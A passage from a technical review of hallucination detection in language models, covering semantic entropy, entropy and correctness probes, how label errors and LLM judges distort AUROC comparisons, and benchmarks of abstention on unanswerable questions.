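*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower figures. Over eight question-answering datasets, the AUROC of semantic entropy averaged about 0.64 for Llama-3-8B and 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024. For GPT-4o-mini, the average token probability of a single answer did better than semantic entropy on all eight datasets. The tests differ too much from those of Farquhar and colleagues to show a decline from 0.790. For example, Villani and colleagues used a smaller model to compare meanings and a version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions.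 They tested ten models in all, including three versions of GPT-4.1 from 2025. A score based on the token probabilities of one answer beat semantic entropy in 72% of the 80 pairs of model and dataset, with about a tenth of the computation, although the difference in average rank was not statistically significant.

One reason for such varied results is that datasets and models differ in how many errors repeat across samples. If a share $s$ of the wrong answers are self-consistent, the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

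$$\text{AUROC}=(1-s)\,A_{\text{varying}}+s\,A_{\text{self-consistent}}$$

For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, Tan and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.52 on self-consistent errors and 0.92 on other errors. With these values, the overall AUROC would be 0.82 if a quarter of the errors were self-consistent and 0.72 if half were. A developer who has no labels for a task does not know this share. The accuracy of semantic entropy can therefore change from one task to the next, even though it has no training data that could be mismatched with the task.

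The way developers train chat models may increase the share. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) sampled ten answers to each question from TruthfulQA. All ten answers fell into one group for 28.5% of questions with the assistant version of Qwen3-14B, compared with 1.0% with the base model. The figure was 5.5% for a Llama model and 1.0% for a Mistral model, so the effect depends heavily on the model and its training. In a separate series of models, most of the change came from training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On a sample of 200 questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of about 0.51. TruthfulQA is an especially hard test for semantic entropy because a model is likely to repeat a common misconception in every sample.

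Reasoning similarly makes a model's wrong answers more likely to match. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested Qwen3, which can answer with or without writing out its reasoning first, using the same weights. The paper compared the two modes at two model sizes on five sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with eight samples per question. Reasoning raised the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500. The increase remained when the analysis was limited to questions that both modes got wrong at least twice.

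Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14%. Althoubi studied majority voting, not semantic entropy, but the result implies that any agreement-based detector has fewer errors to find and that each is harder to spot. Althoubi also cites Ding (2026), who tested GPT-4.1 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. When more than 80% of the model's samples agreed, it was still wrong 48% of the time. Some of that agreement came from the order of the answer options, so the figure may overstate the problem for open-ended questions.

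### Training a probe on entropy

Semantic entropy's other drawback is the compute needed to generate extra samples. Kossen and colleagues, from the same Oxford group as Farquhar, avoid most of it with a linear probe that predicts semantic entropy from a single hidden state. To train the probe, they sample ten answers to each training question, compute the entropy, and label the question "high" or "low". They set the threshold between the two labels so that the entropies within each group are as similar as possible, which requires no correctness labels. They then fit a logistic regression to predict the label. Once trained, the probe needs no extra samples and can make its prediction before the model starts to answer.

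The researchers compared these entropy probes with probes trained on correctness, using five models and four question-answering datasets. When training and test questions came from the same dataset, the two kinds predicted wrong answers about equally well, with the entropy probes' average AUROC between 0.020 lower and 0.028 higher, depending on the model and answer length. On other datasets, the entropy probes' AUROC was higher in every case, by 0.022 to 0.105, but they still did worse than semantic entropy computed from ten samples. The paper is inconsistent about how the probes were tested on other datasets. According to the text, they were trained on one dataset and tested on the rest, but a figure caption describes the reverse. Either way, the test datasets were new to the probes, but all four datasets contain factual questions, so the change of task was small.

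Kossen and colleagues suggest that entropy probes transfer better than correctness probes because entropy is a property of the model, so the hidden states should contain it more directly. Correctness also depends on facts outside the model, and its labels can be noisy. In support of this explanation, they found that probes predicted entropy more accurately than correctness. They also suggest that a correctness probe may learn which subjects a model does well on in one dataset, which would help little on another.

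In one experiment, the researchers added a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's entropy estimates also fell, even though its training data had no such passages. But a probe trained on entropy can learn shortcuts. BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low entropy because they have few possible answers. The researchers think the probe for Llama-2-7B scored so highly on BioASQ partly because it recognised yes-or-no questions.

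An entropy probe also doesn't have to transfer from another task. A developer can sample answers to questions from the new task, compute their entropies, and train the probe on those, even if nobody knows the right answers. Contrast-consistent search, another method without correctness labels, has no such measurable target. However, an entropy probe can't improve on the entropies it is trained on. If the model repeats a wrong answer ten times, the training label is low entropy, so the probe learns to treat that question as safe.

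### Confident errors

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, studied confident errors on questions the model can answer. They selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, then changed the prompt and looked for wrong answers. For instance, when told to be truthful, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Across models, datasets and three measures of certainty, models were highly certain of 9% to 43% of the wrong answers they gave to natural-sounding prompts. With semantic entropy, the share was 15% to 31% for the three instruction-tuned models.

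These shares cover only errors on questions the model could otherwise answer, so they exclude any misconceptions it learned from its training text. They also depend on the threshold for "high certainty", which Simhi and colleagues set using labelled answers. Because these errors disappear under a different prompt, a detector that reworded the question between samples might catch some of them. Farquhar and colleagues propose rewording as an extension of their method.

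Confident errors also limit how much a system can lower its error rate by refusing to answer. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers have an entropy of zero and 90 of those are wrong. The strictest threshold that still accepts any answers accepts all 600, with an error rate of 15%, and the system can only avoid those errors by refusing every question. Phillips and colleagues found a similar limit with Ministral 8B on BioASQ, where no entropy-based score could bring the error rate below 15% unless the system refused nearly all questions. Adding a correctness probe made lower error rates possible, but the probe needs correctness labels.

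Tan and colleagues' results let us compare label-free detectors directly with probes transferred to a new task. They trained probes on science questions and tested them on trivia, and the reverse, with four models. On self-consistent errors, the transferred probes had AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.79, compared with 0.53 to 0.75 for P(True) and 0.36 to 0.54 for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy's low scores are almost a direct result of how the researchers selected these errors, since an error repeated in every sample has an entropy near zero. But on varying errors, which semantic entropy is designed to catch, the transferred probes did about as well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.92 compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for semantic entropy.

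So labels from a similar task can be more useful than no labels. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because the researchers trained separate ones for the two kinds of error. Both datasets also consist of short factual questions, and probes often fail when the new task differs more from the one they were trained on.

### Is it only clustering?

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the main uncertainty methods for language models are all forms of unsupervised clustering, which sorts data into groups without labels. Semantic entropy explicitly groups answers. Other methods build a network of similarities between answers and estimate how many groups it contains. They argue that P(True) tests whether an answer falls in a region of the model's hidden states associated with high confidence. A clustering algorithm can measure how tight its groups are but not whether they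 match anything in the world, and these methods likewise measure whether answers are stable, not whether they are true.

The argument is less convincing for P(True). The evidence is a plot in which the hidden states for answers with high and low P(True) fall in different regions. But the model computes P(True) from those hidden states, so some separation would appear whatever the score measured.

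The objection applies to semantic entropy whether or not one calls the method clustering. The score depends only on the model's samples, so the same ten samples get the same score whichever answer is true. A trained probe also uses only the model's internal state once it is in operation, but someone has checked its scores against the truth on at least one task. Researchers likewise need to measure on each task whether agreement among samples is a good guide to truth, and they need known correct answers to do so.

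Chen and colleagues also show that different methods flag different questions. They ran Qwen2.5-32B on a set of science questions and took the 10% that each method rated most uncertain. Of the questions that semantic entropy or P(True) selected, only 8% were on both lists, compared with about 5% for two random selections. This suggests that the two scores do not measure a single quantity called uncertainty. Either score could still be useful, since ensembles benefit from scores that differ.

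Chen and colleagues discuss the reply that an uncertainty score should measure what the model believes. On this view, if the model has firmly learned a falsehood, a low score is accurate and the fault lies with the model. They answer that users need to know which outputs are wrong, and that researchers already accept this standard when they grade detectors by AUROC against correctness labels.

Farquhar and colleagues never claimed to catch every error, and they say their method "does not guarantee factuality". They argue that confabulations make up a large share of errors. Semantic entropy beat a supervised probe that can in principle detect errors of any kind, which they take to suggest that confabulations are a principal category. That inference depends on the probe being a good one, and it comes from older models answering from memory. On Qwen3 4B the correctness probe did better, and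 Tan and colleagues' results suggest that errors that vary between samples make up a shrinking share as models grow. The claim was reasonable for the models of 2024, but the share needs to be measured again for each new model and task.

Chen and colleagues recommend more supervision: training models to express uncertainty, checking individual claims against outside sources, and using conformal prediction to turn scores into guarantees. They also want every method to pass tests on code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. These steps make sense where answers exist, but on a task without labels they rely on supervision transferring from other tasks, and most of them are unavailable for questions that nobody can answer. Semantic entropy can still be computed for those questions, but nobody can check how often a low score accompanies a wrong answer.

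### Choices that still depend on known answers

Detectors that group sampled answers by meaning need a way to decide when two answers mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for this because its judgements agreed well with those of human raters and led to good detection. Even so, when a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1 October 1998 and sometimes to 1998, the method counted two meanings and wrongly flagged a confabulation. Whether the exact day matters depends on why the user is asking. The grouping method can also change the result a great deal. Liu found that grouping ten samples by shared wording put them all in one group for 40% of TruthfulQA questions, while using numerical representations of their meaning did so for 79%. On specialist questions, the model comparing the answers may not understand them well enough to tell whether they are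 equivalent.

Temperature matters because a model that always picks the most likely token gives the same answer every time, so the entropy is zero for every question. Farquhar and colleagues report that their method was not particularly sensitive to the details of sampling. In Liu's tests, the share of questions whose answers all fell into a single group was 62% at a temperature of 0.3, 40% at 1.0 and 38% at 1.5. Very low temperatures therefore hurt the method, but raising the temperature above 1.0 helps little.

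The formula also has two versions, standard and discrete. Farquhar and colleagues found that they performed similarly, but Villani and colleagues measured 0.56 for the standard version and 0.68 for the discrete one with GPT-4o-mini on simple arithmetic problems. A developer needs labelled answers to tell which version works better.

The threshold is the hardest setting to choose without labels, because the range of possible entropies depends on the type of question. A model that guesses at random on a yes-or-no question has an entropy of at most 0.69, since there are only two possible meanings. In the sotorasib example, where six of ten answers were right, the entropy was 0.90. With a threshold of 0.8, a detector would accept the random guess and refuse the better-informed answer. Phillips and colleagues set their thresholds on labelled answers from the same dataset. Without labels, a developer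 can still refuse the 20% of questions with the highest entropy, but cannot know how many of the remaining answers are wrong.

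## How far can the answer key be trusted when an answer exists?

When a question has a recorded answer, each label used to compute an AUROC comes from a rule that compares the model's answer with the dataset's reference answer. Either the reference answer or the comparison can be wrong, which can make the label wrong.

### From reference answer to mark

The reference answer may be wrong or out of date. An answer key written in 2017 would list Theresa May as Britain's prime minister, so a model that names the current one would be marked wrong. Other questions have more right answers than the dataset lists. Joseph Priestley and Carl Wilhelm Scheele discovered oxygen independently, but if the dataset lists only Priestley, "Scheele" is marked wrong. A wrong reference answer can also make a model's wrong answer count as right, if the model has learned the same error.

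The simplest comparison rules count shared words. ROUGE-L, a measure designed for grading summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Its length divided by the number of words in the model's answer is the precision $P$, and its length divided by the number of words in the reference is the recall $R$. The usual score combines them:

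$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Researchers count an answer as right if its word-overlap score is above a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Paris" has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 1/6, so it scores 0.29 and is marked wrong at either threshold. Wrong answers can pass when the reference is a full sentence. If the reference is "The capital of France is Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Lyon" shares five of its six words and scores 0.83.

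*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) measured how well such rules agree with people. Qwen2.5-7B answered 450 questions from TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA in one brief sentence each, and four people marked every answer. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Rule | Kappa with human raters |
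| --- | --- |
| ROUGE-L, threshold 0.5 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L, threshold 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 |
| ROUGE-L, threshold 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 |
| ROUGE-L recall, whole reference required | 0.71–0.75 |
| LLM judge (Qwen2.5-72B) | 0.80–0.85 |
| Another human rater | 0.83–0.86 |

Recall does better because extra words don't lower it, although a model could inflate its recall by listing several answers. No single threshold works well for the usual score across datasets. On TriviaQA, ROUGE-L had a kappa of 0.41 to 0.47 at a threshold of 0.1 but under 0.10 at a threshold of 0.3. On SimpleQA, its kappa was 0.10 to 0.13 at a threshold of 0.1 and 0.38 to 0.48 at a threshold of 0.3.

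These figures apply only to the comparison step. Raters were instructed to treat the reference as authoritative and ignore their own knowledge, so a rater who did so would mark a true answer wrong whenever the reference was false.

### How good are LLM judges?

LLM judges usually agree with human graders on easy comparisons. In *HALP* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, GPT-4 matched the consensus of three experts on 97% of 200 answers. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) reports 94% agreement on 138 responses to programming requests. Its judge was wrong about 11% of the responses it labeled as hallucinations. Most disagreements concerned code that called a nonexistent function from a real software package.

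Responses are harder to label correctly when they rely on long documents. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, built TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 responses to questions with supporting documents of up to 94,000 characters. An LLM judge matched the final human labels on only 74.9% of responses. Single human annotators matched them on only about 77%, even after training, so the researchers collected up to six votes on each item.

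The direction of a judge's errors depends on the model and its prompt. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5.4 with one prompt erred mostly by marking sound answers as hallucinations, and a second prompt reduced these errors. Claude Opus 4.7 changed much less between the two prompts, while Llama-3-8B shifted towards missing hallucinations. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations still treat the judge's output as the truth or correct it only with rough rules.

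### What happens when a judge replaces ROUGE

In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) scored the same detectors against two sets of labels, one from ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and one from GPT-4o-mini. The table shows AUROCs for Mistral-7B's answers to NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google. EigenScore and eRank measure how much a model's hidden states vary.

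| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | LLM judge labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Average token probability | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy moves from last to first among these four. The largest fall, from 0.852 to 0.584, is 31% of the starting score; the paper reports it as 45.9% because it divides the fall by the lower score. ROUGE did not inflate every result. With Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy averaged 0.751 under ROUGE and 0.760 under the judge across three datasets, although eRank fell from 0.765 to 0.638.

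Three people marked 200 of Mistral's answers to check which labels were better. They agreed with 40% of ROUGE's "wrong" labels and 74% of the judge's. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two rules disagreed, so both would probably do better on ordinary answers. The judge's labels are better than ROUGE's, but they still contain errors.

Answer length alone was a fairly good detector, even under the judge's labels. When the prompt included five example answers, the average length of Mistral's sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713 over the three datasets, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy and 0.635 for token probability. On Llama, length scored 0.721, semantic entropy 0.773 and token probability 0.784. Wrong answers tended to be longer, perhaps partly because Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations, and a refusal is usually longer than a one-word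 answer.

Santilli and colleagues found the opposite: length ranked last among their detectors when an LLM judged correctness. They had asked for a single brief sentence every time, which leaves less variation in length for a detector to use. Since length can signal errors in one setting but be useless in another, any new detector needs to beat length in the setting where people will use it.

### What random label errors do to AUROC

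Suppose that a share $a$ of the answers marked wrong are really right, and a share $b$ of those marked right are really wrong. Suppose also that the errors are random, meaning that among the answers that are really right, the mislabelled ones have the same distribution of risk scores as the rest, and the same holds for the answers that are really wrong. Let $A$ be the true AUROC.

For a random pair of one answer marked wrong and one marked right, there are four possible cases:

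| Answer marked wrong is really | Answer marked right is really | Probability of this case | Probability that the first scores higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wrong | right | $(1-a)(1-b)$ | $A$ |
| right | wrong | $ab$ | $1-A$ |
| right | right | $a(1-b)$ | $\tfrac12$ |
| wrong | wrong | $(1-a)b$ | $\tfrac12$ |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the rows gives

$$A_{\text{measured}}=(1-a-b)\,A+\frac{a+b}{2}$$

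*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proved this result. With a true AUROC of 0.85, $a=0.10$ and $b=0.05$, the measured value is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.075 = 0.7975. A perfect detector would score 0.925 with the same $a$ and $b$.

Subtracting 0.5 from both sides makes the formula easier to read:

$$A_{\text{measured}}-0.5=(1-a-b)(A-0.5)$$

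Random errors therefore pull every score towards chance by the same factor. They make good detectors look worse and detectors that rank answers backwards look better. As long as $a+b$ is less than 1, random errors don't change which of two detectors is ahead, but they shrink the gap, so researchers need more answers to see it.

But the order of the detectors did change when Janiak and colleagues replaced ROUGE, and changes this large are unlikely to be due to chance because NQ-Open has more than 3,600 questions. At least one of the two sets of labels must contain errors related to the detectors' scores.

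### When the labels and the detector make the same mistake

In the earlier six-answer AUROC example, the detector scored 0.875 because it ranked B, which was right, above C, which was wrong.

Now suppose the comparison rule mistakenly marks one right answer as wrong. If that answer is F, which has the lowest risk score, the AUROC falls to 0.56. If it is B, the AUROC rises to 1, because the label agrees with the detector's one mistake. The average over the four right answers is 0.75, exactly what the formula gives for $a=1/3$ and $b=0$. The formula gives the average effect of errors that fall at random, but errors on answers the detector also gets wrong can raise its score.

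Santilli and colleagues show that any feature that influences both the labels and the risk scores can distort a comparison in this way. Their main example is length. A long answer tends to get a low ROUGE-L score, and it also has a low total probability because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. A detector based on total probability therefore flags the same long answers that ROUGE-L tends to mark wrong by mistake. Confidence measured by total probability had a rank correlation of 0.7 with ROUGE-L's labels (at a threshold of 0.1) and only 0.1 with the LLM judge's labels.

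A probe can learn the same bias from its training labels. Santilli and colleagues trained one probe on ROUGE-L labels and another on labels from an LLM judge. The ROUGE-trained probe largely learned to measure length. Its confidence had a correlation of −0.7 with answer length and 0.1 with the judge's marks. The judge-trained probe's confidence had a correlation of 0 with length and 0.4 with the judge's marks.

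Janiak and colleagues tested the effect directly by repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers. Repetition adds no information, but with ROUGE labels the AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repeat and to 0.964 after four.

LLM judges are less sensitive to length, but they can share other mistakes with a detector, especially one that is itself a language model reading the answer. The TRIVIA+ experiments show how large this effect can be by grading detectors against three sets of labels: human labels, labels from an LLM judge (about a quarter of them wrong), and human labels with 15% flipped at random. The table gives F1 scores. SelfCheckGPT looks for contradictions between a response and further samples.

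| Detector | Human labels | LLM judge labels | 15% flipped at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM judge with three worked examples | 0.692 | 0.929 | 0.613 |
| LLM judge with an optimised prompt | 0.670 | 0.912 | 0.607 |
| SelfCheckGPT using Claude | 0.675 | 0.763 | 0.611 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.663 | 0.708 | 0.620 |

The first two detectors are variants of the judge that produced the labels, so they repeat many of its errors, which are then counted as correct. The four detectors score within 0.03 of one another against human labels, but the first leads the last by 0.22 against the judge's labels. The judge flagged about 1.4 times as many hallucinations as people did, and F1 tends to rise when the flagged class is larger, which may partly explain the smaller gains for the other two detectors.

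Errors copied from human annotators had a different effect. When Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues replaced 15% of the labels with those of annotators whom the majority had overruled, F1 changed by at most 0.014. Replacing them with randomly chosen dissenting votes lowered F1 by 0.03 to 0.06. The researchers suspect that people disagree mostly on borderline responses, where detectors make errors in both directions. So label errors that depend on the response do not always inflate a detector's score, but they do when the labels and the detector are wrong about the same responses in the same direction.

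Noisy labels did less damage in training than in grading. Fine-tuning Mistral on any of the four kinds of noisy label lowered its F1 on clean labels by 0.02 to 0.03.

### Comparing detectors under one protocol

Besides their labels, studies differ in their prompts, models, numbers of samples and rules for refusals. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, held these constant for 16 detectors on 17 datasets, mainly with four Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. All detectors scored the same responses, and those that needed extra samples used the same five. GPT-4o-mini produced all the labels using the reference answers, and the researchers excluded refusals.

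On question answering, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.81, depending on the model. Average token probability scored 0.67 to 0.76, and semantic entropy scored 0.59 to 0.66. With Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy scored 0.63 in OpenHalDet but averaged 0.76 in Janiak and colleagues' test. OpenHalDet's score may be lower because it used half as many samples and included multiple-choice questions, which have few possible answers.

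Access to a model's internals made little difference on average. On Llama-3.2-3B, detectors that used hidden states averaged 0.659 over all the datasets, those that used token probabilities 0.665, and those that used only text 0.661. How a detector used the hidden states mattered more, with averages in that group ranging from 0.567 for contrast-consistent search to 0.755 for MIND, which trains a classifier on hidden states without human labels.

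The results also varied by task. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier reached an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 at detecting whether a model had called a software tool correctly, while no detector exceeded 0.70 on news summaries. GPT-4o-mini judged every task, but it may be less accurate on summaries than on tool calls, which would lower the measured AUROC on summaries even if the detectors worked equally well on both. Li and colleagues also trained and tested each detector on the same dataset, so their results show how detectors compare across tasks but not how well a detector trained on one dataset works on another.

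*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detectors on six datasets, running every detector on Llama-3.3-70B and a few on eleven other models. It identifies two confounds in earlier work. Many papers test detectors on one or two datasets with a single model, so a detector may work only for that combination. Four of the six datasets also put ready-made right and wrong answers in the prompt, so a detector can succeed by recognising differences in wording.

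Part of the paper's evidence is a baseline that compares the words of the hallucinated and reference answers. Its AUROC is 0.98 on HaluEval and 0.69 to 0.89 on the other three datasets. This evidence is limited because the baseline needs the reference answer, which a real detector would not have. The results for DRIFT, the paper's own probe, are better evidence. DRIFT measures how hidden states change between layers, and its AUROC on HaluEval fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. The TRIVIA+ study supports the same conclusion, since its fine-tuned Mistral had an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval's deliberately generated hallucinations and at most 0.67 on natural ones.

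The researchers say HaluBench is one of two datasets without this problem. On HaluBench, DRIFT and the classifier by Azaria and Mitchell both scored 0.91, while P(True) scored 0.60 and SelfCheckGPT 0.54. But in the paper's main results, the word-comparison baseline scored 0.77 on HaluBench, so this dataset may also contain clues in its wording.

The other dataset is RAGTruth, where error rates differ greatly between tasks, as Dubanowska and colleagues showed. In PARALLAX, Hussain and Kantarcioglu call RAGTruth unsolved and state that all 22 detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.57, although their own results include one at 0.78 and another at 0.39. Other studies also contradict them. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier scored 0.46 in PARALLAX but 0.70 to 0.78 in OpenHalDet, and Rathmayr and colleagues' probes scored 0.88 to 0.89. PARALLAX used only 500 responses, which leaves about 400 for training,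 far fewer than Rathmayr and colleagues used. OpenHalDet had its own models write new responses and GPT-4o-mini label them, so the three studies measured different things even though all of them report results on "RAGTruth".

### When different labels look like a failure to transfer

These problems particularly affect transfer tests, which compare scores from two datasets. Even if the same judge labels both, the score can show a false drop. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Suppose this judge labels two datasets, and a detector has a true AUROC of 0.85 on both. The model is right half the time on one dataset and 90% of the time on the other.

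| True accuracy | Marked wrong but right ($a$) | Marked right but wrong ($b$) | Measured AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.64 |

The easier dataset has so many right answers that the 10% the judge rejects by mistake outnumber the real errors it catches. The measured AUROC drops by 0.08 even though the detector works equally well on both datasets. Switching to a different judge, or from a judge to ROUGE, could produce a larger drop.

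Comparing the transferred detector with one trained on the new dataset is fairer, because random label errors pull both scores towards 0.5 by the same factor. These errors therefore make the loss from transfer look smaller than it is. But systematic label errors can still distort the comparison. A probe trained on the new dataset can learn the biases of the rule that labelled it, as the ROUGE-trained probe learned length. A transferred probe has not been trained on those labels, so part of the gap between the two can come from the first probe's skill at predicting the labelling rule, which doesn't help find wrong answers.

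The same kind of bias can make detectors seem to transfer better than they do. If ROUGE scores determine which answers count as correct in both datasets, a detector that mostly measures length may do well on each. Its results would look like evidence of a general signal of error, but it would fail if the answers were checked properly.

Rules for labelling refusals can have similar effects. Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as wrong, while OpenHalDet left them out. A probe trained under the first rule may learn to recognise refusals, which would not help it on a dataset that leaves them out.

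Label errors cannot explain every failed transfer, however. Random errors would reduce a true AUROC of 0.85 to 0.50 only if $a+b$ equalled 1, and the labels would then carry no information. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia-trained probes fell to near chance on GSM8K, but probes trained on GSM8K predicted its labels reasonably well, so the labels did carry information. GSM8K's answers are also single numbers, which are easy to compare with a reference. The failed transfer is therefore probably real. Drops of 0.05 or 0.10 between datasets with different labelling rules are more doubtful, especially if one rule is ROUGE or the study has no detector trained on the new dataset.

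Researchers can check an answer key by hand. Suppose they look up the truth for 100 answers marked wrong and 100 marked right, and find that 10 in the first group and 5 in the second were labelled incorrectly. Rearranging the formula then corrects a measured AUROC of 0.7975 to 0.85. But $a$ could plausibly lie anywhere between 6% and 17%, and that uncertainty alone gives a range of about 0.83 to 0.88. The correction is valid only if mislabelled answers have similar risk scores to correctly labelled answers of the same kind, so researchers should check this too. Checkers must be able to find the right answer themselves, since anyone who only compares the model's answer with the reference will repeat the reference's mistakes.

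## What kinds of question can humans not answer?

Humans may be unable to answer a question because nobody available can find the right answer, or because nobody anywhere can. An ideal detector's report should depend on which of these is the reason.

### Four cases

An expert may know the answer when the labeller does not. A crowd worker can only guess whether sotorasib targets KRAS G12C or G12D, but a cancer specialist can answer. The ideal score does not depend on who labels the question. It is low if the model has learned the drug's target and high if it has not.

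In other cases an answer exists but nobody has found it. One example is P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. As of early December 2026, nobody had proved it either way. A detector should give a faulty proof a high score and a sound one a low score, even before any mathematician has read it.

Humans also cannot yet answer some questions about the future, such as who will win the 2030 football World Cup. The ideal score for a forecast is the probability that it turns out wrong. If a team has a 20% chance of winning, an answer naming that team should get 0.8.

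Finally, a question may have no single answer:

- "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" has two right answers, and either should get a low score.
- "Who is the prime minister?" names no country, so the detector should report that the question is incomplete.
- "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" rests on a false premise. A "yes" should get a high score, and a reply that leopards have no wings should get a low one.
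- "Should voting be compulsory?" asks for a value judgement. The detector should report that people disagree, because a probability of error makes sense only if such questions have right answers.

For the drug, the proof and the football match, a detector's score should rise only when the model itself cannot answer the question. If people cannot answer a question, the model often can't either, because models learn mostly from human writing, but a model can answer some questions that its labellers cannot.

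### AbstentionBench

Datasets of "unanswerable" questions usually record whether anyone should answer, not whether a particular model can. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 such datasets, with over 35,000 questions in total. It labels each question by whether a model should abstain, and sorts those that call for abstention into six groups: unknown answers, false premises, out-of-date information, subjective matters, missing context and unclear intent. The first group includes unsolved problems and future events, but questions that only experts can answer count as answerable.

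The main measure is recall, the share of "should abstain" questions on which the model abstains. An LLM judge decides whether the model abstained, and an answer with enough caveats counts as abstaining. The judge was right on 88% of replies that people had also labelled.

Models did well on questions whose answers are unknown, with near-perfect recall on one small set of them. They did worst on medical questions with all details about the patient removed, where recall was close to zero. Model size made little difference to average recall, which was 0.66, 0.64 and 0.68 for Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

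Training models to reason made them abstain less. Abstention recall fell from 0.66 to 0.46 in a reasoning version of Llama 3.3 70B, and from 0.71 to 0.43 in a reasoning version of Qwen 2.5 32B. The paper reports the average drop as 24%, but this is 24 percentage points, or about 35% of the starting level.

That comparison rests on two models, and the size of the effect varies. *AbstentionBench* also tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1, whose recall of 0.66 was close to GPT-4o's 0.69. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) measured how training on mathematics with reinforcement learning changed F1, which also penalizes needless abstentions. F1 fell by 1 to 3 points on a 100-point scale for Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, but by 15 points for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

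### Do models notice that a problem is ill-posed?

Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a problem and then gave a definite answer anyway. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, studied this with mathematics problems made unsolvable, for example by deleting a key fact. They told five reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The models did so on only 17% to 54% of the unsolvable problems. In the other cases, they invented the missing fact or repeated the same reasoning until they ran out of tokens.

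The researchers then interrupted the reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the circular cases, the model could reply "I don't know" at one of these points. They also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and many gave the right reason, but asking this reveals that something is wrong. Their probes, which avoid this difficulty, were trained on 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems. The probes' accuracy on new problems rose during the reasoning and mostly passed 0.8 by the end. Part of that rise may come from the model's written doubts, which also affect its hidden states.

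In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) later trained probes on Qwen3-4B's hidden states, taken before the model began reasoning, to separate solvable problems from ones with a missing premise. The probes' AUROC averaged 0.957 across layers. In its written reasoning, the model pointed out the flaw in nearly four out of five unanswerable questions, but it still answered 42.7% of the questions whose flaw it had pointed out.

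Li and Gu reduced this to 4.5% with ten training steps on a single problem about the cost of a payphone call, with the initial rate left out. They trained the model to match its own behaviour when told that it may abstain, which required no correctness labels. The original probes worked almost equally well afterwards (0.955), which suggests that training changed how the model used the signal, not the signal itself. After training, the model needlessly abstained on 3.2% of answerable questions, up from none. Li and Gu note that longer training raises this figure on hard science questions, where gaps in the model's knowledge resemble missing premises, so the model can confuse the two.

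The signal also appears in models from other families. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) paired valid mathematics and code prompts with impossible ones, such as requests to divide by zero. One direction in the hidden states separated the two with an average AUROC of 0.939 across 11 models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Adding or subtracting this direction during the model's computation changed how often some models pointed out the problem. Du and Hu warn against treating all unanswerable questions as one category, because what counts as an acceptable answer differs between an impossible calculation, a passage that lacks the answer and a false premise.

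Unsolved problems are a separate kind. P versus NP, for example, has no missing premise and breaks no rule, so there is no reason to expect a probe that detects ill-posed questions to flag it.

### Newer models

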